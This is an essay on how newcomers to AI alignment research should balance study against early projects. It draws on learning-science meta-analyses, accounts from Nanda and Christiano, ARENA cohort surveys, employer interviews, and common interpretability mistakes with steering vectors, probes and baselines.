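Educational psychologists have run many trials of this sort, mostly on much shorter lessons. Much of the recent argument goes back to *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006), which attacked discovery learning, problem-based learning and several related methods. Kirschner and colleagues argued that working memory can hold only a few new items at once, so novices who search for a solution have little capacity left for learning. They added that experts can draw on long-term memory, so the advantage of guidance starts to shrink once learners know enough to guide themselves.

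Critics objected that the paper lumped together methods that give students very different amounts of help. Matuschak observes in a reading note, *Kirschner et al*, that these methods often give students heavily supported versions of what professionals do. In *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work*, a reply to published commentaries, Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) insisted on randomised experiments that change one variable at a time. That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because we can learn little about a method with plenty of guidance from evidence against minimal guidance.

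**Worked examples.** The best-known evidence for guidance comes from problems set out with their full solutions. In a typical experiment, as The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* explains, one group alternates between studying worked examples and solving problems, a second group only solves problems, and both then take a test. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto, Clerjuste and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, pooled 181 results from 55 studies, with students from elementary school upwards. They measured the effect as

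$$g = \frac{\text{mean of one group} - \text{mean of the other}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

with a small correction for sample size, and found an average of 0.48 in favour of worked examples. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student in the worked-example group did better than about 68 per cent of the comparison group. Correct examples worked better than incorrect ones. Prompting students to explain the examples to themselves reduced the benefit, which is surprising, since that sounds like good study advice.

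Much of what a newcomer does in the first month, such as writing a training loop or fitting a probe, resembles this mathematics, so it is probably a good idea to read a working probe before writing one. An article in *Communications of the ACM* applies the same literature to computing courses. It calls the literature strong evidence that teachers are doing something wrong, but says it offers few obvious answers about what to do instead.

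The benefit of guidance reverses as people learn more. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that support that relieves a novice's working memory can become useless or even harmful for someone more knowledgeable. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod measured this effect in a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that students with little prior knowledge learned more from high-support teaching, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more from low-support teaching, by about 0.43. The reversal was strongest in higher education, the setting closest to alignment training.

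There is no exact cutoff between low and high prior knowledge, and a person's level can differ by subject. A software engineer may be an expert in Python and a beginner in statistics. These results suggest that she should skip the programming lessons and take the statistics slowly, rather than ask whether she is "ready" for projects in general.

Some researchers have students attempt a problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. In productive failure, a version developed by Manu Kapur of ETH Zurich, students work on a problem that is beyond them, usually fail, and then get a lesson that builds on their attempts. ETH Zurich's press release *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) describes a university course where students could try such problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60 per cent did so, and their success rate was 20 per cent higher than the historical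 average of 55 per cent. However, they chose to do the extra work, so they may have been keener students anyway.

A meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur, announced in the same release, is better evidence. It pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which one group solved problems before instruction and the other did so afterwards. Students who tried the problems first scored, on average, 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding concepts and applying them to new problems (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The order made no measurable difference to how well students carried out procedures. The advantage of trying first was larger when teachers followed the full productive-failure design, including group work and a lesson built on the students' own solutions.

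Sinha and Kapur looked for studies among articles that cited Kapur's work on productive failure, so they may have missed relevant research that didn't cite it. About half the comparisons were not strictly randomised, so the groups in them could have differed in other ways, such as having different teachers. The 0.36 figure is safer than the "true" effect of 0.87 that Sinha and Kapur estimate after allowing for publication bias, because the method behind the higher figure uses only statistically significant results and can overestimate the average when effects vary between studies.

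Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, found the opposite in randomised experiments with Year 5 pupils learning about energy efficiency. In the first experiment, with 64 pupils, those who had instruction first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson. They also object that a comparison lesson in productive-failure research covers a single problem in several ways, which few teachers would choose to do. Sinha and Kapur reply to this kind of criticism that strict experiments often weaken both methods to make them comparable.

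The findings may conflict partly because the studies differed in who the learners were and what they studied. Sinha and Kapur themselves found a slight advantage for instruction first among pupils in second to fifth grade. *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2019) suggests that the better order may depend on how many connected pieces the learner must hold in mind at once. Backpropagation has many such pieces, so a beginner may do better to see it worked through before trying to derive it.

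### How far these results apply to alignment research

Most of the experiments lasted hours or days. Nearly three-quarters of Sinha and Kapur's comparisons concerned mathematics and physics, and they say the field needs more studies of postgraduates and professionals before anyone can generalise to those groups. The tests had known answers, someone else had chosen the problems, and no participant spent three months on a research question that might have no answer.

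Another difference, at least as important, is that both groups in a typical comparison of the two orders cover the same material, while newcomers to alignment are deciding what to learn as well as when. The main attraction of just-in-time learning is that they can leave out most of the syllabus, and a comparison with a fixed syllabus can't test that.

The results can still help with smaller decisions. Before reading a chapter on evaluating classifiers, a newcomer might spend an hour trying to work out why a probe could score well without detecting truth. That is close to what Sinha and Kapur studied. Their findings are weak evidence for starting a three-month project with no preparation, because their students got a lesson soon after failing.

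### Guided and unguided projects

That lesson is the main difference between a project with a mentor and one without. Suppose two newcomers each build a truth probe that scores 95 per cent on new statements. The first shows it to her mentor, who asks how well a classifier would do given only the words. She tries this and gets 94 per cent. She then reads about baselines, with a good reason to remember what she reads. Her project worked much like productive failure, with an attempt first and instruction afterwards. The second newcomer works alone, doesn't think of the comparison, and writes up his 95 per cent as a discovery about the model.

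Both started with a project and knew the same amount of machine learning. The arguments for just-in-time learning apply well to her because her mentor can spot gaps that she can't. He needed to learn about baselines before he began.

Newcomers without a mentor can still check their work if they replicate a published result, because they can compare their results with the published ones. ARENA's exercises come with tests that serve a similar purpose. Someone working alone on an original question has no such check, which is another reason to begin with mini-projects based on published work, as Nanda advises.

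Sinha and Kapur found that trying a problem before instruction helped with most subjects, but that instruction first worked slightly better for general skills, such as designing an experiment that changes one variable at a time. They tentatively suggest that students doing such tasks can't easily tell which of their actions failed. This small effect came from short lessons, so it is weak evidence. But choosing a control or a baseline is the same kind of skill, and a newcomer without a mentor would be wise to learn it from worked examples before relying on their own results.

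## What do researchers' histories and training programmes show?

The experiments on learning lasted hours or days, but becoming an alignment researcher takes months or years. Evidence on this longer period comes from some researchers' accounts of how they got started, and from training programmes' surveys of their participants and interviews with the people who hire them. In almost all of it, people are reporting on themselves or their colleagues.

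### How Nanda and Christiano started

Nanda's guide gives newcomers a month for the basics, but he didn't start that way himself. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, having done internships in finance and received a job offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He told 80,000 Hours that he realised he didn't know what alignment research involved, so he took a gap year and did three internships to find out. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, he says he worked on mathematical theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, fairness and robustness at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. None of it really appealed to him. Then Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, offered him a job at Anthropic, where he was about the fourth person on the interpretability team.

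In the two interviews, Nanda does not describe a period of studying machine learning before the internships. He seems to have learned what he needed while working, with experienced people nearby. Those are unusually good conditions for just-in-time learning, and he already knew a lot of mathematics.

The mathematics probably helped. After leaving Anthropic, he led his first research project, on a small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. He was surprised to find that the model represented numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them using trigonometric identities. Someone who had taken a good machine-learning course but knew little mathematics could have missed the pattern in the same numbers.

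Looking back, Nanda thinks he underrated Olah's offer, including the personal mentoring. He tells people who are hesitating to "just do it now". He also jokes that the most important thing behind his early success was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD", but his serious view of doctorates is milder. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, which people should leave when a better research job comes along. He persuaded one student, Josh Engels, to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team, though he admits to being biased about that. He also says that doctorates often suit people who want to start new research agendas, because they are free to choose their own questions. All of this is weak evidence about how long to study before a first project, since PhD students spend much of their time on projects.

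Paul Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then went into alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a program can learn from data, so he began alignment work knowing far more of the second layer than most newcomers do.

In the 2021 question-and-answer thread *AMA Paul Christiano alignment researcher*, Christiano says that spending three to six months learning machine learning on his own helped him get started, "despite being a bit of a digression". He would probably recommend the same to others but wouldn't digress further than that. He wants newcomers to understand machine learning reasonably deeply and subjects such as algorithms and economics less deeply. For practice, he suggests replicating machine-learning papers and adding something small, partly because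 finished work helps people find mentors.

Christiano is the clearest case here of an established researcher who thinks months of study were worthwhile, but it is unclear how many hours he studied. Three to six months is 130 to 260 hours at ten hours a week, or 520 to 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week. His experience could therefore support either Nanda's month or most of Mukobi's seven levels. The material has also changed, and his study may have included little or nothing about transformers, which date from 2017.

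### Newcomers who taught themselves

The writer of *ARENA learning experience* kept a log while working alone through an older version of ARENA's exercises. The total was 42.7 hours, about one working week:

- 8.7 hours on fundamentals
- 8.0 on transformers and interpretability
- 16.0 on reinforcement learning
- 10.0 on training at scale

This log is better evidence than a guess, but it doesn't show that a beginner can cover the fundamentals in a day. The writer skipped a ray tracing exercise, three parts of the backpropagation material, some interpretability exercises, and most of the last chapter. The introduction to reinforcement learning was a refresher for them, so they had studied at least some of the subject before. Being selective is sensible for someone who can judge what to skip. The log doesn't record whether a project followed, so we can't tell if any of the omissions mattered.

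Another newcomer went much more slowly. They discovered AI safety in June 2025, halfway through a master's thesis. They had most of the prerequisites for modern machine learning but little experience with transformers or reinforcement learning. They used ARENA as an outline and often left it to build things from scratch. Their first transformer, a translation model, scored 27.45 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, compared with 27.30 for the published original.

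Next they built a version of GPT-2, and made a mistake. In each block of GPT-2, the code is supposed to compute

$$x + f(\text{norm}(x)),$$

where $x$ is the vector coming into the block, $\text{norm}$ rescales it, and $f$ is a step such as attention. The newcomer's code overwrote $x$ with the rescaled version first, so it computed $\text{norm}(x) + f(\text{norm}(x))$. The original vector no longer passed through to later blocks. The code ran and the model learned, only less well.

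They call this the biggest lesson of the project. It is also a good example of an unnoticed error by someone who already knew a fair amount of machine learning. They knew where the paper said to put the rescaling step, and still got it wrong in code. Their finished GPT-2 scored 29.82 per cent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, and the published model scored 31.45 per cent.

Reading had worked less well for them. At university they read a popular illustrated explanation of transformers before every machine-learning exam, but they say they didn't fully understand transformers until they built one. They were also still confused about PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, after finishing ARENA's exercises on it, and then rebuilt it from scratch.

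By the spring of 2026 they had done all this and worked through the evaluations material, but were only about to start building things of their own. People whose opinion they valued had told them to stop re-implementing other people's work. If they had followed Nanda's guide, they would have started a mini-project months earlier. But re-implementing GPT-2 taught them about a bug they would never have found in a quick interpretability project, where they would have used a model somebody else had written. Whether they needed that lesson depends on whether they go on to write models themselves.

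Outright regret about studying too long is rare in accounts like these. Mukobi's later warning against too much study comes close, as does Kwa's preference, after a year of preparation, for learning most things when he needs them. A former doctoral student complains more specifically that they learned how to get unstuck, when to ask for help and how to stay motivated only in the few months after leaving their PhD, though much of this drew on their experiences during it. Studying more machine learning wouldn't have helped with those problems.

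### Survivorship bias

People who studied for a year and then gave up rarely write about it or get interviewed. The same is true of people who started a project too early, got nowhere and went back to their old jobs. Because of this survivorship bias, we hear mostly from those who succeeded and can easily mistake what they did for what works.

A small calculation shows how far wrong this can go. Histories of successful researchers tell us what share of them studied briefly. A newcomer wants to know the chance of success after studying briefly. The two are related by

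$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{short})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{long})}=\frac{P(\text{short}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{long}\mid\text{success})}\times\frac{P(\text{long})}{P(\text{short})}.$$

Even if most established researchers started after only a short period of study, that wouldn't show that starting early works better, because most people who failed may have studied briefly too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 per cent of established researchers studied only briefly, but so did 90 per cent of everyone who tried. Those who studied briefly would then have succeeded about a quarter as often as those who studied for longer ($\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{1}{9}\approx 0.26$). Nobody has collected the real numbers. Even with them, we'd have to ask whether the people who studied briefly did so because they already knew more.

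Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, and that someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people for reasons that have little to do with ability. In a 2023 interview for The Inside View, he and his interviewer roughly estimated that five people were working on interpretability when he joined, and he put the number in 2023 at 30 to 50. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him later for 80,000 Hours, spoke of hundreds.

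When only a handful of people worked in the field, a newcomer with a new idea and rough technique could make a real contribution because nobody else had tried the idea. Now that hundreds do, somebody has probably already done the obvious experiment, and reviewers know which baselines to ask for. Entry has also become more competitive. ARENA reports about 280 applications for its sixth run, about 370 for its seventh and 571 for its eighth. Only 27 people started the eighth, fewer than one for every twenty applications.

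Some things have become easier since Nanda began. He points to much better teaching materials, programmes like MATS and more jobs. He couldn't have followed a guide like his own when he started, so his history is poor evidence that today's newcomers can do without preparation. Christiano's history is also poor evidence that they need three to six months, because much of that time may have gone on working out what to learn.

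Nanda has a better basis for his advice than his own history alone, because he has supervised about 50 people in four years and can compare how they started. But he chose most of them himself, and says he still filters for a certain kind of person.

### Two ARENA cohorts

ARENA asks all participants to rate their own skills before and after the course. Its seventh run, in January and February 2026, had 29 participants. Its eighth, from 25 May to 26 June, started with 27, of whom 26 finished. Participants rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) and estimated how many weeks they would have needed to learn each week's material to the same standard alone.

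| Subject | ARENA 7.0, before and after | ARENA 8.0, before and after | Weeks to learn alone, 7.0 | Weeks to learn alone, 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network fundamentals | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 | Included in fundamentals | Included in fundamentals |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
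| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

(ARENA also gives 6.3 for the later interpretability rating in the eighth run.)

In the eighth run of ARENA, 25 people attended the optional fundamentals week and two skipped it, although they had all got through a competitive selection and twelve of the finishers held or were working towards a doctorate. Eight of the finishers had already worked or done research in AI safety, so at least six people chose to go back to the fundamentals after they had started working in AI safety. We can't conclude that they needed the week, because it was part of the course and ARENA recommends it, so they had little to lose by attending except time. In the seventh run, whose participants rated their fundamentals slightly higher, six of the 29 skipped it.

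The participants' average estimate for learning the fundamentals alone was 2.6 weeks, or about 104 hours at 40 hours a week. That is 12 times the 8.7 hours in the self-taught newcomer's log. The gap is partly because the newcomer skipped some parts and partly because the participants were guessing. Their guesses also varied widely between cohorts, as the previous cohort's estimate was 1.6 weeks.

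The combined estimates for fundamentals and interpretability vary less between runs, at 4.8 weeks (192 hours) for the seventh and 5.0 weeks (200 hours) for the eighth. Nanda allows up to 200 hours for roughly the same material. The match is partly luck, because ARENA's fundamentals include image networks that Nanda leaves out. But the participants had no reason to aim for his number, so the match mildly supports his month as a realistic time for people like them. They rated their fundamentals at around 6 out of 10 on arrival, and someone starting at 1 or 2 would probably take longer.

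Speed may matter less than the estimates imply. One participant in the eighth run said they could have taught themselves the material almost as quickly, so ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

Participants gave their second set of ratings on the last day, four weeks after the fundamentals week ended. In between, they built transformers, trained agents and did a project. The increase in the fundamentals ratings therefore reflects what they learned by using the fundamentals as well as what they learned in that week. In the seventh run, the average even includes the six people who skipped the fundamentals week. The ratings don't show how much the week itself contributed, which is what a newcomer deciding whether to study first would want to know.

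The differences between the two cohorts are mostly too small to interpret. ARENA says that participants' ratings vary widely but doesn't publish the spread. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the standard error of the difference between cohorts would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{26}+\frac{2^2}{29}}\approx 0.54,$$

so the half-point gap in starting fundamentals could easily be chance. The gap of a full point in reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss. ARENA thinks that the lower starting ratings in the eighth run came from doctoral students outside AI safety who were especially aware of what they didn't know. This is plausible, and it is also a good illustration of the trouble with self-ratings, because a more academically senior group rated itself lower.

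The rise within each cohort is too large to be chance, but it may not measure learning accurately, because people who rated themselves too low at the start would show a larger rise than they actually made. Asked at the end whether they had judged their initial knowledge accurately, most people in the eighth run said yes, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and two said they had overestimated. In the seventh run, ARENA found roughly equal numbers in all three groups.

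Ratings for specific tasks ended higher than ratings for whole subjects. In the eighth run, confidence in building a simple one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, with 16 of the 26 giving themselves full marks, while the rating for interpretability as a whole ended at 6.4. Confidence in building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6, while the rating for reinforcement learning as a whole ended at 6.0. Both kinds of rating may be accurate, because an exercise with a known answer makes people better at that exercise and also shows them how much of the subject they have left to learn.

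The comments on the evaluations week are more relevant to the gaps that could hurt a first project. Participants thought this week was the easiest to learn alone, but some wanted more explicit guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. These are core skills, and these participants noticed that they lacked them after three weeks of machine-learning lessons.

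ARENA surveyed only the people who attended, so nobody knows how they would have done without the course. Applicants it turned down might have learned just as much at home in five weeks, or might not have started. Job outcomes don't settle the question either, because the six people who finished the eighth run with full-time safety jobs lined up had all received their offers before it began. ARENA credits the course with starting two hiring processes.

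When ARENA asked participants to name the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned machine-learning skills or knowledge, and 12 mentioned personal connections. In the seventh run, 14 of 29 mentioned machine learning and 12 mentioned connections. A course in technical skills attracts people who feel they lack them, so a survey of researchers in general might give different results.

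### What employers look for

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills that candidates lack. He concentrated on technical safety work but also covered policy. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, so we don't know how many of the 23 mentioned any particular gap.

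Machine learning is one of the gaps. The interviewees said that the deeper technical training that bootcamps provide "remains important". They also wanted people who could navigate large codebases, learn existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and judge how carefully to write code that may last a day or several years. The report describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

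Newcomers could read too much into the mention of bootcamps, because the interviewees were talking about people they might hire, who have usually finished at least one project already. The report also doesn't specify which parts of machine learning candidates lack, and someone weak in statistics would need different study from someone weak in transformer internals. MATS trains researchers, so it has some interest in finding that they need training, although it also reports criticism of programmes like its own. Some organisations told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

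The shortage of supervision explains much of what employers ask for. Organisations have too few senior people to train juniors, so they hire those who can work with little help. They said the best evidence of that is a reference from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, which they weigh above credentials, interviews and even publications. A newcomer gets such a reference by working on a project with somebody, not by taking another course. This is a reason to start a project early, separate from any about how people learn.

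The interviewees described two quite separate kinds of safety job at frontier AI companies. People in research jobs test new ideas, while those in implementation jobs put ideas into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not also make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Implementation needs senior software engineering skills that people usually build over years in industry, and the companies fill most of these jobs from their own staff. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have expertise in a specific area, such as evaluating language models.

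Nanda, who hires for a team at Google DeepMind, gives a slightly different picture. He told 80,000 Hours that companies look mainly for research ability, preferably proven, and engineering skill. He said machine-learning engineering is part of that but matters a bit less than it used to, since fewer researchers now train their own models. He also passed on a colleague's appeal for fast, capable engineers, who could speed up the safety team's research without really knowing anything about machine learning. The MATS interviewees covered many more organisations, some small enough that one person has to do everything, so both accounts could be accurate.

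Most technical organisations now prefer people who can quickly run experiments within an established research agenda, but a majority expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. They expect AI to take over more routine experiments, and they already find that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools than junior ones do.

### What mentors noticed in 2022

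Three years before the MATS employer interviews, a contractor for the programme asked seven of its current and former mentors about their most promising scholars in the summer and autumn of 2022, and about what the others lacked. Some mentors, especially those who did research on language models, mentioned machine learning and practice in using language models. But the interviewer was struck by how often the answers concerned motivation and social skills. The best scholars kept going when their first idea failed, and asked for help when they were stuck. Others wasted a lot of time trying to work everything out alone. Mentors also valued clear ideas about AI risk and the ability to explain a problem concisely in a meeting.

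The interviews don't show that machine learning matters less than persistence, because MATS had already selected these scholars, and a skill that everyone in a group has won't explain who does best in it. One person who had trained machine-learning researchers for about eight years made a similar qualification when discussing the interviews. He would nearly always choose someone outstanding at two or three of the listed qualities over a mathematics olympiad winner, but he was assuming that every candidate could get above-average grades in a science or engineering degree at a good university.

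Another reader pointed out that politeness could also have shaped the answers. A mentor may find it awkward to say that the better scholars were simply cleverer. The answers also come from seven people describing two cohorts, before most of today's courses and tools existed, so they are weak evidence about newcomers in 2026.

The mentors' complaint about people who don't ask for help fits the argument that a mentor makes an early project safer, since a mentor can't fill a gap that nobody brings up. Even when scholars do speak up, mentors don't catch everything. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he takes on about eight scholars at a time, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He gives them his judgement about what to work on and which experiments to run, which takes him little time and would take them years to develop. He often doesn't read their code ("I just hope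 it's not full of bugs"), so they have to find most of their own coding errors.

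## Which gaps hinder newcomers to interpretability?

Nobody has counted the mistakes that newcomers to interpretability make. The next best option is to break a typical exercise into steps, identify what each one requires, and compare those requirements with mentors' complaints and errors in recent papers.

### Building a happiness vector

Nanda suggests an exercise that works well for this. A language model writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The newcomer runs GPT-2 Small on all 64 and stores its activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. Then they subtract one average from the other:

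$$v = \text{mean(happy activations)} - \text{mean(sad activations)}.$$

While GPT-2 Small writes new text, the newcomer's code changes each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. Another language model rates how happy the new texts sound, and the ratings should go up.

The activations come from the residual stream. GPT-2 Small keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each of its 12 blocks reads these vectors and adds something to them. The residual stream is the running total. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the model's input to its output. The self-taught newcomer's GPT-2 code damaged this stream by overwriting $x$. Later blocks read whatever is in the stream, so a vector added halfway through can change everything the model writes.

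Suppose that, in two dimensions, two happy prompts give (4, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (3, 1), and two sad ones give (1, 3) and (1, 1), with mean (1, 2). The difference between the means is $v$ = (2, −1). If the model computes $h$ = (1, 1) while writing, adding $\alpha v$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives (2, 0.5), which is closer to the happy mean. Using $\alpha = 10$ gives (21, −9), which is far from anything the model normally computes, so the text will probably be gibberish.

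Someone who tries only one value of $\alpha$ may therefore conclude that the vector does nothing, or that it breaks the model, when another value would have worked. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of ways to steer models, tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on five instructions and scored it on five others. Raising the strength always made the models follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers tested, the concept first showed up more in the text as the strength rose, and then less.

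| Step | Knowledge it uses | Mistake that stops the code | Mistake that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the prompts | Experimental controls | A failed call to the language model | Happy prompts contain more exclamation marks |
| Store activations | Tensor shapes, outline of the transformer | Stacking prompts of different lengths | Reading from one block and adding at another |
| Average and subtract | Vectors and means | Subtracting vectors of different sizes | Including the first token or padding |
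| Add $\alpha v$ | The residual stream | Using a vector from a wider model | Trying one value of $\alpha$ |
| Rate the texts | Baselines, sampling error | A rating in words where the code expects a number | Asking only about happiness |

Nanda tells readers to leave out the first token because its activation is often huge and behaves unlike the others. Suppose its activation is (0, 300) in every prompt, happy prompts have ten tokens and sad ones have twelve, and the remaining tokens have the averages above. Averaging over all tokens now gives about (2.7, 30.9) for happy and (0.9, 26.8) for sad, so $v$ comes out near (1.8, 4.1) instead of (2, −1). Its second number mostly reflects the greater length of the sad prompts. If all the prompts had the same length, the first token would cancel out, so the same code can work on one set of prompts and fail on another. A general machine-learning course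 is unlikely to mention any of this, but printing the size of the activation at each position would quickly reveal the problem.

Fixing a crash can also introduce an unnoticed error. PyTorch can't stack prompts of different lengths into one tensor, so the code crashes, and the usual fix is to add padding tokens to the shorter prompts. The code then runs, but any average over tokens includes the padding unless the newcomer masks it out.

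The rating step needs as much care as the vector. A text that repeats "happy" forty times may get full marks for happiness. In AxBench, a language model gave each text 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency, and Wu and colleagues combined the three scores by their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

which falls to zero if any score is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 1.33.

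Even a rise in the combined score needs a control, because $v$ would not be zero if happiness made no difference to the activations at all. With $n$ prompts in each group, $d$ numbers per vector and an average variance of $s^2$ between prompts, chance alone gives $v$ an expected squared length of

$$\frac{2ds^2}{n} = \frac{2 \times 768 \times s^2}{32} = 48s^2.$$

That is a length of about $7s$ from noise alone, so the newcomer should also try a random vector of the same length, or one computed after shuffling the happy and sad labels. Nanda gives a published example of what can happen without this control. RMU is a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and the paper that introduced it attributed the method's success to a meaningful steering vector. Later work found that a random vector worked just as well, because any sufficiently large vector broke the model.

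### Training a probe on the same prompts

A newcomer can also use the 64 prompts to train a linear probe, similar to the truth probe, that distinguishes happy activations from sad ones. Fitting it takes only a few lines of code with a standard library, so crashes are rare, and nearly all the risk is in trusting a misleading score.

Data leakage is when information from the test data influences the training or the choice of method. Language models often write near-duplicates, so "I passed my exam!" may end up in the training data and "I passed my exam today!" in the test data. Leakage can also happen through the researcher's choices. Suppose a newcomer holds back 16 prompts, trains a probe at each of the 12 layers, and reports the layer with the best test score. A probe that guesses at random gets at least 12 of the 16 right with probability

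$$\sum_{k=12}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\frac{1}{2^{16}} \approx 0.038.$$

If the 12 layers were independent, at least one would do this well about 37 per cent of the time. Layers of one model resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but probably still well above 4 per cent.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by using validation data to choose each method before scoring it on test data. They point out that picking the best of many probes by test score could have misled them.

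Class imbalance causes trouble when newcomers move on to realistic data. If 1 per cent of messages contain threats, a probe that always predicts "no" is 99 per cent accurate. Researchers often use AUC instead, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so a useless probe gets 0.5. A probe with a good AUC can still be hard to use. If it catches 90 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, then in 10,000 messages it will find 90 threats and raise 495 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of the messages it flags are threats.

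Omitting a baseline is the mistake most likely to turn an ordinary result into a false discovery. Wu and colleagues tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in text. Linear probes had an average AUC of 0.940, while a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's internals, reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues say the classifier exploits statistical quirks in text written by language models, and a language model also wrote the happy and sad prompts. Without a word-counting baseline, a newcomer who reports an AUC of 0.94 can't tell how much of it comes from the model's internal representation of happiness.

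Real data sets have similar shortcuts. In a data set of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

Other failures appear only when the data change. A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. Testing on held-out English sentences would not have revealed this drop. The newcomer has to work out what other data the probe should handle, and test it there.

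### What mentors and newcomers report

Nanda's complaints are mostly about this kind of judgement. He often sees people show that a technique gets decent results without checking whether an obvious alternative does better. They may also tune their own method carefully and the baseline hardly at all, or rely on weak evidence because they think only a positive result is worth sharing. When novices find something puzzling, they tend to overlook dull explanations, for example that one part of the model matters for every input, not just their prompt.

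Some of his warnings concern narrower technical knowledge. For example, he suggests comparing a model's scores with official ones to catch a wrong chat template. Nanda and Smith consider problems with tensors the main PyTorch hazard, and they strongly recommend learning einops and einsum, two tools that make the programmer name each dimension. Naming the dimensions prevents some silent errors as well as crashes, since multiplying along the wrong dimension of a square matrix raises no error.

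These observations come mainly from one mentor and aren't based on counts. He selects his scholars, so he probably sees few people who can't yet program or multiply matrices.

Newcomers say less about machine learning than one might expect. A recent graduate who replied to Nanda's guide described reading and worrying so much about the right thing to work on that they got much less done. Another beginner asked how to tell a new question from one whose answer is already obvious. More coursework wouldn't solve either problem. But people can't report errors they never noticed, so such accounts make delays and indecision look more important than false results.

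### Experienced researchers miss baselines too

Sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case. They split a model's activations into thousands of candidate features, and for a couple of years many interpretability researchers had high hopes for them. If the features match the concepts a model uses, probes built on them should perform well, especially when data are scarce or noisy.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 data sets. They checked whether a practitioner with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, would get better results by adding probes built on sparse autoencoders. With plenty of balanced data, the new probes had the best validation scores on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them made the average test result slightly worse. Adding them also didn't help on average when training data was scarce or the classes were unbalanced. The new probes did worse than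 logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, the student whom Nanda persuaded to leave his doctorate, led the work as a MATS project, with Nanda as senior author. They admit that some of their early conclusions favoured sparse autoencoders until they tried proper baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the accompanying post, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months before.

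One of their comparisons shows how hard it can be to find the right baseline. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders. They summarised a text by taking each feature's highest value over all the tokens and, for fairness, did the same with each coordinate of the ordinary activation vectors. This handicaps the baseline, because individual coordinates usually don't have separate meanings, as a sparse autoencoder's features are meant to. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the highest values are (3, 3), a vector that occurs at neither token.

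Kantamneni and colleagues replaced this baseline with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot u), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}},$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training sets $u$ and $q$. Against probes that used only the last token, sparse autoencoders with the highest-value summary had won on 19.6 per cent of data sets. Once both sides could choose between their single-token and whole-text versions, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

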